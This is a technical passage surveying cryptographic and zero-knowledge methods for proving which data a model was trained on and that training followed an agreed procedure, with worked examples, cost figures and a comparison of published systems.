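### A government that endorses the model too

In the running example, the regulator certifies the data and every clinic checks the training proof for itself. Sun and Zhang (2023), in *PoT*, short for Proof of Training, give both tasks to a government agency or a data protection watchdog. Their protocol has three steps:

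1. A developer such as OpenAI commits to the model weights and the training set. It proves to the agency that the data pass certain quality tests and that it followed the prescribed training procedure.
2. The agency endorses the commitment to the pair of weights and data.
3. A copyright owner, such as an artists' representative, asks whether a particular work is in the training set. The developer proves that it is or that it isn't.

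The copyright owner needs to check only the endorsement and the short answer to its query, and can leave checking the training proof to the agency. It therefore has to trust the agency about the training as well as the data. The endorsement can come only after training, so every new model needs a new endorsement, unlike with the regulator's certificate.

The agency doesn't see the data. Sun and Zhang treat a curious agency as a threat to privacy, and the developer's proofs are supposed to reveal nothing about the data or the weights. The developer therefore doesn't have to trust the agency with secrets, but an agency that sees only proofs can't read contracts or telephone patients to confirm permission. The queries in step 3 partly make up for this by letting people who never gave permission look for their own works. However, each owner has to ask, and the check misses any copy that differs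 even slightly from the original.

Sun and Zhang tested these queries on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. They drew the images that should be present from the training set and the absent ones from the separate test set. With SHA-256, the proofs contained the following numbers of hashes and took the following times to check:

| Images queried | None in the training set | Half in the training set | All in the training set |
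|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 147 hashes, 0.99 ms | 1,342 hashes, 41 ms | 2,530 hashes, 79 ms |
| 100 | 1,036 hashes, 6.3 ms | 12,987 hashes, 460 ms | 24,962 hashes, 870 ms |
| 1,000 | 7,163 hashes, 53 ms | 126,617 hashes, 7.1 s | 246,158 hashes, 17 s |

The largest proof is about 7.9 megabytes. Proving that an image is in the training set takes roughly 250 hashes, compared with 16 in an ordinary Merkle tree of 50,000 leaves. This is close to the 256 bits of a SHA-256 output, which suggests a very deep tree with a fixed position for every possible hash, similar to the one Sharma uses. In such a tree, the path for an absent image can stop at the first empty branch. MD5 and SHA-1 gave smaller proofs in tests, but researchers have found collisions for both, so neither makes a binding commitment.

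The proofs gave the right answer for every image. For comparison, Sun and Zhang cite a best accuracy of 63.7% for membership inference, which guesses from a model's behaviour whether an image was in its training data. However, the proofs need a cooperative developer and a commitment to the data it really used, whereas membership inference works without the developer's help.

That last condition depends on the training proof in step 1, and Sun and Zhang didn't report any test of it. They implemented only the proofs of membership and non-membership, which by themselves show just whether an image belongs to a committed list. The three-page paper sketches methods for the data quality tests, the training procedure and an extension to training across many separate data holders, but gives no measurements for them.

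### Replacing part of the inspection with computation

Some claims in the certificate are about the file itself. The company can prove in zero knowledge that c_D contains no patient number twice, that all ages lie between 18 and 100, or that 48% to 52% of the patients are women. Garg and colleagues propose such proofs of statistical properties alongside the proof of training, so that regulators could choose which properties to check without access to the data.

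*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) compares two other ways to check a proportion, such as the share of X-rays that come from girls. In the one that takes less computation, the verifier trains many models, some on data with the required share and some on data without it. It then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their first-layer weights, and applies this classifier to the company's model. The company has to reveal its weights, and the classifier makes mistakes.

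The more reliable way uses two servers run by separate firms. The company splits each number x in its data into two shares that look random and add up to x modulo a fixed number. Each server gets one share, so neither can read the data on its own. Together they compute the proportion and then train the model on the same shares, which stops the company from passing the test with one dataset and training on another. The verifier no longer needs an authority to count the records, but it has to trust the servers to follow the protocol and not to pool their shares.

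Because this second method takes a lot of computation, Duddu and colleagues combine it with the first. The verifier can set the classifier to limit wrongful acceptances to 5%, and companies that the classifier rejects can ask to be tested with the second method. Alternatively, the verifier can limit wrongful rejections to 5% and use the second method for random checks on companies that passed.

A program that sees only the data cannot establish consent. If a thief copies the hospital group's file, the program gives the same output on both copies, but only the hospital group has permission to use the data. The program also cannot establish that the labels are true. It may detect that a diagnosis contradicts the blood test in the same record, but a careful forger can make all the entries agree. Nor can it establish whether the patients exist or whether the hospital left out inconvenient cases.

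Digital signatures from the original sources can provide evidence of consent or origin. If each patient signed a consent form with a personal key, the company could prove that it holds 200,000 valid signatures, but somebody would still have to vouch that the keys belong to 200,000 real patients. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes credentials that let people who create or edit data sign claims about their identity. It also mentions microphones that sign what they record, which were not yet on sale. Such a signature could show where a recording came from, but not whether the speaker agreed to its use.

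### Sampling by many inspectors

*SIEVE* (Mbodji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes dividing the inspection among a dataset's users. The plan is designed for collections of computer code, where a typical test is whether each program builds without errors. A sponsor registers the dataset's root hash, the test and an acceptable failure rate, such as 0.5%. A smart contract (a program on a blockchain) then fixes a public random seed that determines which entries volunteers test. Arbiters repeat the tests and jointly sign the results, which any participant can challenge.

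The outcome is a machine-readable certificate called a Confidence Card. It gives the number of entries tested, the number of failures, and lower and upper limits for the failure rate in the whole dataset. The verdict is "clean" if the upper limit is no higher than the tolerance, "dirty" if the lower limit reaches it, and "pending" otherwise. SIEVE uses limits that hold with 95% probability at all sample sizes at once. These are wider than ordinary 95% limits, which would let a sponsor keep testing and stop when the result happened to be favorable.

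If p is the observed failure rate after t tests, the upper limit is the smallest u above p for which

t · [p ln(p/u) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − u))] ≥ ln(2 log₂(2t)/0.05).

In Mbodji and colleagues' example, 7 of 2,500 entries fail, which is 0.28%. Their card shows limits of 0.13% and 0.48%, so the dataset counts as clean at a tolerance of 0.5%. But their formula gives limits of about 0.05% and 0.83% for these numbers, so the verdict should be "pending". Reaching "clean" at the same failure rate would take about 11,000 tests.

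SIEVE is a research plan, and its only empirical work so far is interviews with 18 researchers and engineers. A sponsor could try to make small changes and resubmit until it got a favourable sample. The contract rejects a second submission with the same root hash, but changing one comma produces a new hash and a new seed. The contract's public log would at least show the repeated attempts.

For hospital records, the main obstacle is that the volunteers see the entries they test. The company could instead prove each test's result in zero knowledge, still using the seed to select the records. This would work for tests that a program can run, such as looking for impossible blood pressures, but a person would still have to check the consent forms.

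### Several authorities

If the clinic doesn't want to rely on one regulator, it can ask for signatures from three. Namazi and colleagues use BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, which anyone can combine into one. A regulator has a secret number k and publishes the curve point [k]. To sign a certificate, it turns the text into another curve point P and computes kP. If three regulators sign the same text, the signatures add up to

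k₁P + k₂P + k₃P = (k₁ + k₂ + k₃)P.

The clinic adds the three public keys and verifies the combined signature against the sum, using the same kind of pairing check as for a single signature.

Adding the public keys this way makes fraud possible. If the company could register as the third regulator, it could choose a number x and publish [x] − [k₁] − [k₂] as its public key. The three public keys would then add up to [x], and the company could sign for all three regulators on its own. The usual defence is to make every regulator prove that it knows the secret number behind its public key. The company couldn't do that, because it doesn't know k₁ and k₂.

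Three signatures on the same c_D protect the clinic against one stolen key or one corrupt official. They help less against honest mistakes if all three regulators rely on the same forged consent forms. Three organizations also see the patients' records, which makes a leak more likely. To reduce this risk, the regulators could divide the work, with an ethics board signing the claim about consent and a medical society signing the claim about diagnoses. Each would need to see only part of each record, but the clinic would have to trust both, and both would have to verify that c_D covers the part they inspected.

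Namazi and colleagues consider a different use, where several authorities each sign their own dataset. Combining the signatures saves space but doesn't reduce the trust the clinic places in any of the authorities.

### Organizations that could take the role

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation on the exchange and reuse of health data, introduces a "data quality and utility label" for datasets that is similar to the certificate (Article 78, EUR-Lex). The label is compulsory for data collected or processed with public funding. It covers documentation, accuracy and completeness, quality management, the population represented, and any merging with other data. The list doesn't include a hash, a commitment or a digital signature. Wilińska, in *The Data Quality Framework and Its Practical Impact on Data Quality*, quotes the regulation's definition of the label as "a graphic diagram,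 including a scale".

The data holder, which would be the hospital group in the running example, awards the label to itself. SPMS's *Health Data Holders EHDS flyer* (2025), from the Portuguese health ministry's IT agency, adds that holders must give the national health data access body enough documentation to verify the label. If that body has reason to doubt a label, it must assess the dataset and revoke the label if the data fall short. The regulation does not provide for routine independent inspection before the label appears.

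As of December 2026, the label is still in preparation. QUANTUM, the EU project that developed it, was due to end in September 2026, according to DIGITALEUROPE's *QUANTUM* page. According to Mondaq's *European health data space regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems*, the European Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set the technical specifications, and the rules on reusing health data apply only from 26 March 2029. The specifications could still include a signed commitment.

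The access bodies would be well placed to compute a commitment to the training files. Under Article 73, users can work with the records only inside a secure processing environment and can download only non-personal data, so the company in the running example would not get its own copy. The access body would control the exact files the company trained on and could commit to them without needing anything from the company.

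Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies generative AI models, focuses on whether developers have permission to use their training data. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires all training data to be in the public domain, under a suitable open licence, owned by the developer, or provided for training under a contract with a rights holder. The same rules apply to any third-party models the developer builds on and any models it uses to generate synthetic data. Fairly Trained doesn't certify models that rely on "fair use", the US copyright exception. It launched with nine certified companies.

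Applicants describe their data in a written submission, and Fairly Trained may ask for more information. Depending on revenue, the submission fee is $150 to $500 and the certification fee is $500 to $6,000 a year. Fairly Trained re-evaluates each certification every year and expects companies to report any change in their data practices that would disqualify them. The published requirements include records of the training data used for each model, but don't mention a commitment to those data or a signature on one.

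So neither scheme signs a dataset commitment. Fairly Trained could ask applicants for a Merkle root and sign it along with its decision. But because it reviews a description and not the files, an applicant could describe one dataset and commit to another. To detect this, it would have to open a random sample of the committed files and compare them with the licences.

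## Proving every step of training

After the regulator signs c_D, the company still has to prove clause 3, W = Train(D, settings, seed). The direct way is to write the whole training run as equations and prove that all of them hold. A run of 10,000 steps becomes 10,000 copies of the same block of equations, each with different records and slightly different weights.

### Real numbers in a finite field

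Ordinary training uses floating-point arithmetic. *ZKBoost* points out that its results can vary with the hardware, compiler and rounding mode, so there is no unique run for a verifier to check. Most proof systems also work only with whole numbers modulo a large prime q. Researchers therefore use fixed-point numbers. With a scale of 100, 0.50 becomes 50, 1.20 becomes 120 and −1.40 becomes q − 140. Garg and colleagues read every value above q/2 as negative.

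Multiplication spoils the scale. 0.50 × 1.20 is 0.60, but 50 × 120 is 6,000, so the company has to divide by 100 and round after each product. The field has no operation for rounding. The company instead supplies the rounded result as part of the witness, and the proof checks it. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, check that b is a/c, rounded to the nearest whole number, with

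2a + c = 2c·b + r, where 0 ≤ r < 2c.

If a = 1,680 and c = 100, then b = 17 gives r = 60, which is in the range. If the company claimed b = 18, r would have to be −140, and the check would fail. Without the range condition, the company could claim any b, because every b has some r that fits modulo q.

Earlier proofs of inference always rounded down, which is too crude for training because each step changes the weights only slightly. Rounding to the nearest number raised the accuracy of one small image model from 59.1% to 70.4%.

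Numbers that grow too large cause a different problem. With q = 1,000,003, the product of 10.00 and 10.01 is 1,000 × 1,001 = 1,001,000, which wraps around to 997. After division by 100, this stands for 0.10 instead of 100.10. *ZKBoost* warns that a dishonest prover can trigger such overflows to make a false model pass. To prevent this, it also checks the range of the intermediate values.

### One gradient step by hand

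Take a model that predicts p = w·x, with a single weight w. Training on a record (x, y) tries to reduce half the squared error, ½(y − wx)². The derivative of this with respect to w is −(y − wx)x. Gradient descent moves w a little way in the opposite direction, with a learning rate η:

w′ = w + η(y − wx)x.

Suppose w = 0.50, x = 1.20, y = 2.00 and η = 0.10. At a scale of 100, the step becomes five equations:

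| Quantity | Equation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | p = round(w·x / 100) | 6,000 / 100 = 60 |
| Error | e = y − p | 200 − 60 = 140 |
| Direction | g = round(e·x / 100) | 16,800 / 100 = 168 |
| Change | s = round(η·g / 100) | 1,680 / 100 → 17 |
| New weight | w′ = w + s | 50 + 17 = 67 |

The new weight is 0.67, while exact arithmetic gives 0.668. The clinic knows η and the equations, but not the values of w, x, y or anything computed from them. To end up with 0.70, the company would have to break one of the equations, because the old weight and the record determine every later value.

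A neural network needs the same kinds of equations, with matrices in place of single numbers. The forward pass computes the predictions, the backward pass computes the derivatives layer by layer, and the update changes the weights. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that the backward pass is often structured like the forward pass, so many techniques for proving inference also work for proving training.

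### Checking millions of equations at once

Suppose a step has a million equations. The company moves all the terms of equation i to one side and calls the result dᵢ, which should be 0. The verifier then picks a random number z and asks for

d₁ + d₂z + d₃z² + …

If every dᵢ is 0, the sum is 0 for any z. If any dᵢ isn't 0, the sum is a polynomial in z that is 0 for fewer than a million values of z. In the 128-bit field that Garg and colleagues use, the chance that a random z is one of those values is about 3 in 10³³. The company has to commit to all the hidden values before it learns z, and it then proves the sum with polynomial commitments. In a non-interactive proof, z comes from a hash of the commitments.

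### Functions that are not sums or products

Neural networks also use functions that additions and multiplications can't express directly. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0, so its output is the larger of its input and 0. To prove that c is the larger of a and b, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues require (c − a)(c − b) = 0, which forces c to equal a or b. They also check that neither c − a nor c − b is negative.

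The proof handles exponentials by showing that each input and its output appear as a pair in a lookup table. Greater precision requires a larger table. Raising the scale from 2¹² to 2¹⁵ increased the time to prove one training step on one image from 47.5 to 328 seconds.

Fixed-point arithmetic can easily go wrong in softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities. Suppose the exponentials of two scores are 0.5 and 1, so the probabilities should be 1/3 and 2/3. At a scale of 1,000, the exponentials are stored as 500 and 1,000. Dividing each by their sum, 1,500, and rounding gives 0 and 1, which stand for 0.000 and 0.001. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues multiply the exponentials by 1,000 again before dividing, which gives 333 and 667. Training failed altogether without their version of softmax.

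Another option is to change the function. Logistic regression uses the curve 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) to turn a score into a probability. Garg and colleagues replace it with three straight pieces: 0 below −½, x + ½ between −½ and ½, and 1 above ½. For a score of 0.2, the curve gives 0.55 and the straight line gives 0.70. They cite earlier work in which such changes barely affected accuracy. But the clinic gets a proof about the modified algorithm, so the settings have to name that version.

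### Reading each batch from the committed records

The proof also has to show that x and y come from the dataset committed to by c_D. Because training uses all 200,000 records, the company rebuilds the Merkle tree once inside the proof instead of proving a path for each record. After that, it only needs to prove that each pass uses the same records in a different order.

Two lists contain the same numbers exactly when the products (z − a₁)(z − a₂)… and (z − b₁)(z − b₂)… are equal for every z, and one random z is enough for a reliable test. At z = 20, the lists 5, 7, 11 and 11, 5, 7 both give 1,755. If the company replaced the 7 with an 8, the product would be 1,620. To enforce the order that the agreed seed produces, the company labels each record with its position before running the test.

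*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* measured how much longer proving takes when the proof hides which records are in each batch. Proving a step took 17.9 seconds with hidden record positions and 16.8 seconds with public ones.

### Chaining the steps

Each step proof contains commitments to the weights before and after the step. The commitment to the later weights must match the first commitment in the next proof. The chain begins with the agreed starting weights and ends with c_W. Many training methods keep running averages of past gradients, so the commitments have to cover these too.

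Recursion saves the clinic from having to download and check 10,000 separate proofs. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the company can prove "I have checked a valid proof of steps 1 to 99, and step 100 continues correctly from where it ended." This new proof replaces the old one, so the clinic checks only the last. The company can also merge proofs in pairs, which reduces 10,000 to one in 14 rounds and lets several machines work at once. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, merging 10,000 proofs took 8.7 minutes on four graphics processors (GPUs).

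Recursion saves work only for the clinic. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out that the company's work still grows in proportion to the number of training steps, and they propose a proof that skips the steps.

### Where the signature check attaches

Every step proof has c_D as a public input, and each merger must check that the two proofs it combines have the same c_D. Otherwise, the company could use the certified records in step 1 and the broker's data in the other 9,999. With this check, the final proof refers to a single c_D, which the clinic compares with the c_D in the certificate. The clinic checks the regulator's signature once, outside the training proof, however many steps the run had.

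If the company wants to hide which certified dataset it used, it has to keep c_D secret and move the signature check inside the proof. The check is still needed only once, when the company produces the final proof.

### Logistic regression on 262,144 records

Garg and colleagues (2023) combined two kinds of proof. They used succinct proofs for additions and multiplications, and a technique called MPC-in-the-head for rounding and other awkward operations. In their version, the prover simulates a calculation by 512 imaginary parties, each holding random-looking fragments of the secret values. The prover commits to everything each party sees, and the verifier then inspects a random selection of parties. A false calculation requires inconsistencies among many parties, so the inspection would almost certainly expose one. The inspected parties hold too few fragments to reconstruct the data.

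The imaginary parties can round a hidden number with little computation by adding a random mask to it, revealing the masked sum and removing the unwanted digits from that sum. But with MPC-in-the-head alone, the proof would be about as large as the calculation itself, so the succinct proofs cover the arithmetic.

They tested the system on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 gigabytes of data:

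| Phase | Prover | Verifier | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation before the data arrive | Not measured | Not measured | Under 140 MB (estimate) |
| Data checks | 3,690 s | 2.5 s | 5.3 MB |
| Training (online phase) | 518 s | 24 s | 196 MB |

Ordinary training on the same data takes about 1 second, so the two measured phases took roughly 4,200 times as long. Part of the difference comes from the 128-bit field, in which training takes 11.5 seconds even without a proof. Garg and colleagues did not implement the preparation phase, so the total excludes it. If the company later trains another model on the same records, it can reuse the data checks and would mainly need to run the shorter online phase.

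The online proof is 765 kilobytes per batch of 1,024 records, and 256 such batches make up the full 196 megabytes. The benchmark therefore covers a single pass over the data, and ten passes would produce about 2 gigabytes. An earlier attempt used a general succinct proof system for linear regression, a simpler task, and ran out of memory at 2,000 records. A proof that takes a little over an hour is already practical for a hospital model of this type.

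### A neural network with ten million parameters

Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) applied recursion to a much larger model in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*. Their system, Kaizen, proves training steps of VGG-11, an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, using batches of 16 images. In the latest version of the paper, each step takes 15 minutes to prove, 24 times faster than with general-purpose recursion. The figure in the earlier version was 22 minutes. The final proof is 1.63 megabytes and takes 130 milliseconds to check, regardless of the number of steps.

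The paper's abstract gives the proving time per step but not for a complete run, so the totals here are calculated from it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass takes 3,125 steps and about 33 days of proving. A hundred passes, which is not unusual for such a network, would take almost nine years. If the hospital's 200,000 records were inputs of similar size, one pass would take 130 days.

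The company wouldn't have to wait that long if it used many machines. It could train the model first, saving the weights after every step, then prove the steps separately and merge the proofs. With 130 machines, proving one pass over the hospital records would take about a day, plus the time to merge the proofs, although the total computation would stay the same.

Some published proving times look much shorter. The first announcement of zkDL (IACR, 2023) reported less than a minute per step for a network with 200 million parameters. The revised version reports less than a second, but for 10 million parameters and batches of 64. These times are not directly comparable with Kaizen's 15 minutes, which include the recursion that keeps the final proof short. According to Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, neither system implements softmax, which most classifiers use in training.

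### ZkAudit: a training proof followed by audits

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues designed ZkAudit for situations in which outsiders don't yet know what they will want to ask. In the first stage, the company

1. commits to each training example and publishes the commitments in sorted order;
2. uses a public source of randomness to decide the order in which it processes the examples;
3. proves the training steps one batch at a time, starting from random weights or a public model;
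4. publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

In the second stage, outsiders can ask for the result of any function F of the data and weights from the first stage, and the company proves that each result it gives is correct. It can refuse if the result would reveal too much, for example if F returned the patients' records.

The step proofs for images are about 9 kilobytes each and take 10 milliseconds to check. Fixed-point training reduced accuracy only slightly. On a set of 15,557 skin images, the model identified the disease correctly in 38.5% of cases, compared with 39.0% after ordinary training. On images of flowers and cars, accuracy was 0.7 and 0.6 percentage points lower.

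They ran the training in full but estimated the cost of proving it from proving times and cloud prices. By this estimate, proving a run that comes within one percentage point of ordinary training's accuracy could cost as little as $282.

A copyright audit, which cost $108, compared features extracted from each of 1,020 flower images with those of a rights holder's image. Unlike a hash comparison, this method can find near-copies. Checking whether a film recommender had pushed down a particular title cost $0.42 or $10.59, depending on the precision. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, measured how the recommendations would change if the training inputs had been different, which required proving the training twice.

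### Checking finished decision trees

Hospitals often keep their data in tables, and collections of decision trees are a strong alternative to neural networks for such data. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the patient is over 60, whose answers lead to a number. XGBoost, a popular program, adds up the numbers from many trees, training each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

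Finding a good tree means trying many possible questions and sorting the records again after each one. *ZKBoost* avoids repeating this inside the proof. The company already has the finished trees, so it only has to prove that XGBoost would have chosen them. For each tree, it shows

1. which final branch, or leaf, each record reaches;
2. how large the errors in each branch are, working from the leaves up to the root;
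3. that no other available question would have reduced the errors more;
4. that the number at each leaf follows from the errors there.

Suppose four patients are 45, 55, 65 and 75 years old, and only the two oldest have heart failure. XGBoost starts from a predicted risk of 0.5. This gives each healthy patient an error of g = 0.5 and each sick patient g = −0.5, and all four a weight of h = 0.25. A question that splits the patients into groups L and R then scores

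½ · [G_L²/(H_L + 1) + G_R²/(H_R + 1) − G²/(H + 1)],

where G and H are the sums of g and h for all patients, and the subscripts mark the sums for each group. (The 1 is an adjustable setting.) A split at age 60 scores 0.67, and splits at 50 or 70 score 0.17. The company proves that 0.67 is at least as large as the alternatives, without revealing the ages or the question.

*ZKBoost* includes a mathematical proof that this check accepts a model if and only if the training algorithm would have produced it, so leaving out the search doesn't make the check less strict. The company can also check the trees in parallel, although XGBoost has to build them one after another. On random forests, a simpler kind of tree model, the system was 3 to 6 times faster than Sparrow, the closest earlier system. The fixed-point version of XGBoost stayed within 1% of the standard version's accuracy.

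The prover and the verifier carry out the protocol together, so the company in the running example would have to repeat it with every clinic. A succinct proof, by contrast, can go on a website for everyone to check.

### Fine-tuning a language model

A company that wants a medical chatbot would probably start with an existing language model and fine-tune it on certified data. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and adds to it the product BA of two thin matrices, called an adapter. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while B and A with a thickness, or rank, of 8 contain 65,536 in total. Training changes only B and A, but the proof still has to cover the forward pass through the whole model.

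*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports a working system for proving adapter fine-tuning, including batch selection, the AdamW training method and recursion. On a server with four GPUs, using texts of 2,048 tokens (short pieces of words), each step took 16.8 seconds to prove at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16. The final proof was 4.1 megabytes and took 181 milliseconds to check. When the experimenters secretly changed the learning rate, the proof failed. At rank 8, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 2.2% higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

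The paper doesn't name the base model or give its size, so it is hard to judge from these times how the method scales. It also describes an epoch as 10,000 steps. An epoch normally means one pass over the data, which would take 3,125 steps for the main dataset of 200,000 examples in batches of 64. Proving 3,125 steps at rank 8 would take about 15 hours.

A more serious concern is that the system accepts new weights that deviate from the computed values, to allow for approximation errors. With the default settings, this tolerance is at least 0.003 per weight and step, so over 3,125 steps a company could move a weight by more than 9 without failing a check. AdamW changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, which is often around 0.0001 in LoRA fine-tuning. The permitted error could be much larger than the changes made by training. The paper argues that linking the steps with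 hashes prevents such abuse, but the hashes only fix the sequence of weights and don't limit how far the deviations add up. Exact rounding, as in the worked example above, doesn't allow these deviations.

*VeriLoRA* (2025) also proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the update of a LoRA step. With a base model of 13 billion parameters, proving one step on a single batch takes about 250 seconds on one GPU. At that rate, a run of 3,125 steps would take about nine days.

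### A design for frontier pre-training

All these systems are far from able to prove pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Governance researchers have estimated that proving it would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a design that they expect to add less than 10% to the developer's training costs (*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*).

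The developer first commits to the architecture, the dataset and the starting weights. A regulator could sign the dataset's Merkle root at this point, as it signs c_D. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six intermediate results per layer at every step, and the developer publishes the roots in a chain of hashes. An auditor's device records fingerprints of the traffic between the computers, so that the developer can't invent a training run.

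The auditor later picks steps at random. For each one, the developer loads the saved weights, runs the step again on its GPUs and proves that the intermediate results match the published roots. The proof system checks randomly chosen entries of these results. It reproduces the GPUs' floating-point arithmetic, so the developer doesn't need to switch to fixed-point training.

Most of the savings come from checking only a sample of the steps. If a developer cheated in 1% of the steps, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching it. But if it used forbidden data in only 10 of a million steps, the chance would be 0.3%. The developer also has to make its GPUs' calculations reproducible bit for bit, and to store the weights. For a model with 405 billion parameters, saving the weights at 100 different steps takes 81 terabytes.

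Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not built the system. They give overheads of 1.6% to 8.2% for repeatable training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs, and of 1.6% to 3.3% for a first version of the hashing. Nobody has tested the design at its target sizes of 100 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The researchers expect a working prototype to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems, including how to match the recorded network traffic to the calculations. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, although both are important for current frontier models.

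### The largest model so far

As of December 2026, Kaizen's 10-million-parameter VGG-11 appears to be the largest model with a demonstrated zero-knowledge proof of full training. Such a proof covers all the weights and can extend to any number of steps. However, the published time is for one step, and there seems to be no record of a finished run of that size. *VeriLoRA*'s 13-billion-parameter figure is the size of the base model, most of which stays frozen.

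The following table shows the published times scaled to one pass over 200,000 examples on a single prover. The methods can't be ranked from these times because the models and machines differ too much.

| System | Model | Published proving time | One pass over 200,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression, 1,024 features | 70 minutes for 262,144 records, without preparation | About 1 hour |
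| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Rank-8 adapters, unnamed base model | 16.8 s per 64 examples | 15 hours |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, 10 million parameters | 15 minutes per 16 images | 130 days |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | MobileNet v2, an image model | 47.5 to 328 s per image | 110 to 760 days |

*zkLLMPoT* cites another system that needed about 100 hours to prove training on CIFAR-10 with differential privacy, which adds noise to protect individual records. The paper describes proving every backward pass for large language models as impractical with current techniques, and its own proof omits the training steps.

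## Proving something about the finished model instead

The company could prove a relation between D and W that holds at the end of training, whatever path the training took, instead of proving every step of clause 3. Clauses 1, 2 and 4 can stay as they are, and the amount of computation to prove no longer depends on the number of steps. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that prove each update from systems that certify only a property of the training.

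### Distance from the best possible model

For some simple models, the data and the loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) determine a single best set of weights, w\*. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) gives the company a way to prove that its weights w lie within a small distance ε of w\*, without anyone having to compute w\*.

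The argument needs a loss L that is shaped like a bowl. At the bottom, its slope, or gradient, is zero. If the slope changes by at least m for every unit of distance, a small slope means that the bottom is near:

‖w − w\*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / m.

A loss with this property is called m-strongly convex. The exact m is usually unknown, but many training methods add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to keep the weights small. If the rest of the loss is convex, this penalty guarantees that m is at least λ, so the company can divide by λ instead of m.

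Take the single-weight model p = wx again, with the records (x, y) = (1, 2), (2, 3) and (2, 4), half the squared error as the loss, and λ = 1. The slope of the total loss is

(1² + 2² + 2²)w − (1·2 + 2·3 + 2·4) + w = 10w − 16,

so the best weight is 1.6. If the company's model has w = 1.59, the slope is −0.1, and the company can prove that it is within 0.1/1 = 0.1 of the best weight. The true distance is only 0.01. The bound is ten times too large because the slope really changes by 10 per unit, and the proof counts only the 1 that comes from the penalty. If the company had trained on the broker's data and got w = 1.2, the slope would be −4, and it could not prove any bound below 4.

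The clinic has to know the loss function, including λ, but not the seed, the learning rate or the starting weights. The company can train in ordinary floating-point arithmetic on any hardware.

### Taking away the choice of seed

The motive for this approach was partly efficiency, but it also keeps the company from picking the seed that suits it best. Deriving the seed from the commitment c_D wouldn't fully prevent this, because a company that computes c_D itself can redraw the random strings in it until it gets a seed it likes.

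Tan and colleagues measured the danger by training logistic regression models with 1,000 seeds on each of five datasets. On one set of chess positions, at least one seed reversed the prediction in 13.5% of the cases where the reference model was confident, meaning its predicted probability was below 45% or above 55%. The loss has only one minimum, so the seed mattered only because training stopped before reaching it.

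They then drew 1,000 random models from within a distance ε of the optimum. On survey data about heart disease, the share of predictions that at least one model reversed was as follows:

| Models the company can choose from | Confident predictions | Borderline predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seeds | 1.50% | 48.9% |
| 1,000 models within 0.1 of the optimum | 0.43% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 models within 0.01 of the optimum | 0.00% | 15.5% |

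A bound of 0.1 leaves more room to manipulate borderline cases than a free choice of seed does, so the clinic should insist on a tighter bound.

Random models may miss the worst case, but for logistic regression, the predicted probability for a patient with features x provably differs from the optimal model's by at most 0.25·‖x‖·ε. The heart data have 121 standardized features, so ‖x‖ is about 11 for a typical person. The company could prove ε = 0.0081 on these data, which limits the difference for such a person to about 2.2 percentage points.

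### Models covered and computing time

Rounding could make the slope look smaller than it is. The proof therefore represents every number as an interval, such as 1.58 to 1.60, and always rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. It replaces the logistic curve with two chains of straight lines, one below the curve and one above. Errors can then only loosen the bound. In the tests on the five datasets, they accounted for most of the final bound, contributing 0.0066 to 0.0082 of totals between 0.0073 and 0.0084.

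For the 246,013 people in the heart data, the proof took 4.9 hours on machines with 16 processor cores, and one side sent 106 gigabytes. For 30,162 people with 44 features, it took 13 minutes and 4.3 gigabytes were sent. As with *ZKBoost*, the company would have to repeat the proof with every clinic, although the same check would also work inside a succinct proof. The company commits to its data within this protocol, so the times don't include matching the data to a signed c_D.

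Tan and colleagues estimate that the system of Garg and colleagues would need 145 hours for 1,000 passes over a dataset of similar size. Their own proof needs about 246 times fewer logic gates than a baseline that proves all 1,000 passes. But in proof systems built on additions and multiplications, it needs only 3.7 to 4.6 times fewer multiplications. The baseline needs more multiplications with each pass, so for runs of up to about 200 passes, proving every step would take fewer multiplications than their proof.

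The tests covered logistic regression and support vector machines, another method for sorting cases into two classes. The method also applies to linear regression and to some neural networks whose training researchers have rewritten as a convex problem, but not to networks like Kaizen's VGG-11.

### Why a small slope says less about a deep network

Suppose a model with two weights predicts p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training record has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and y = 2. The weights (2, 0) and (0, 2) both fit the record perfectly, and the slope of the error is zero at both. But for a new patient with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model predicts 2 and the second predicts 0.

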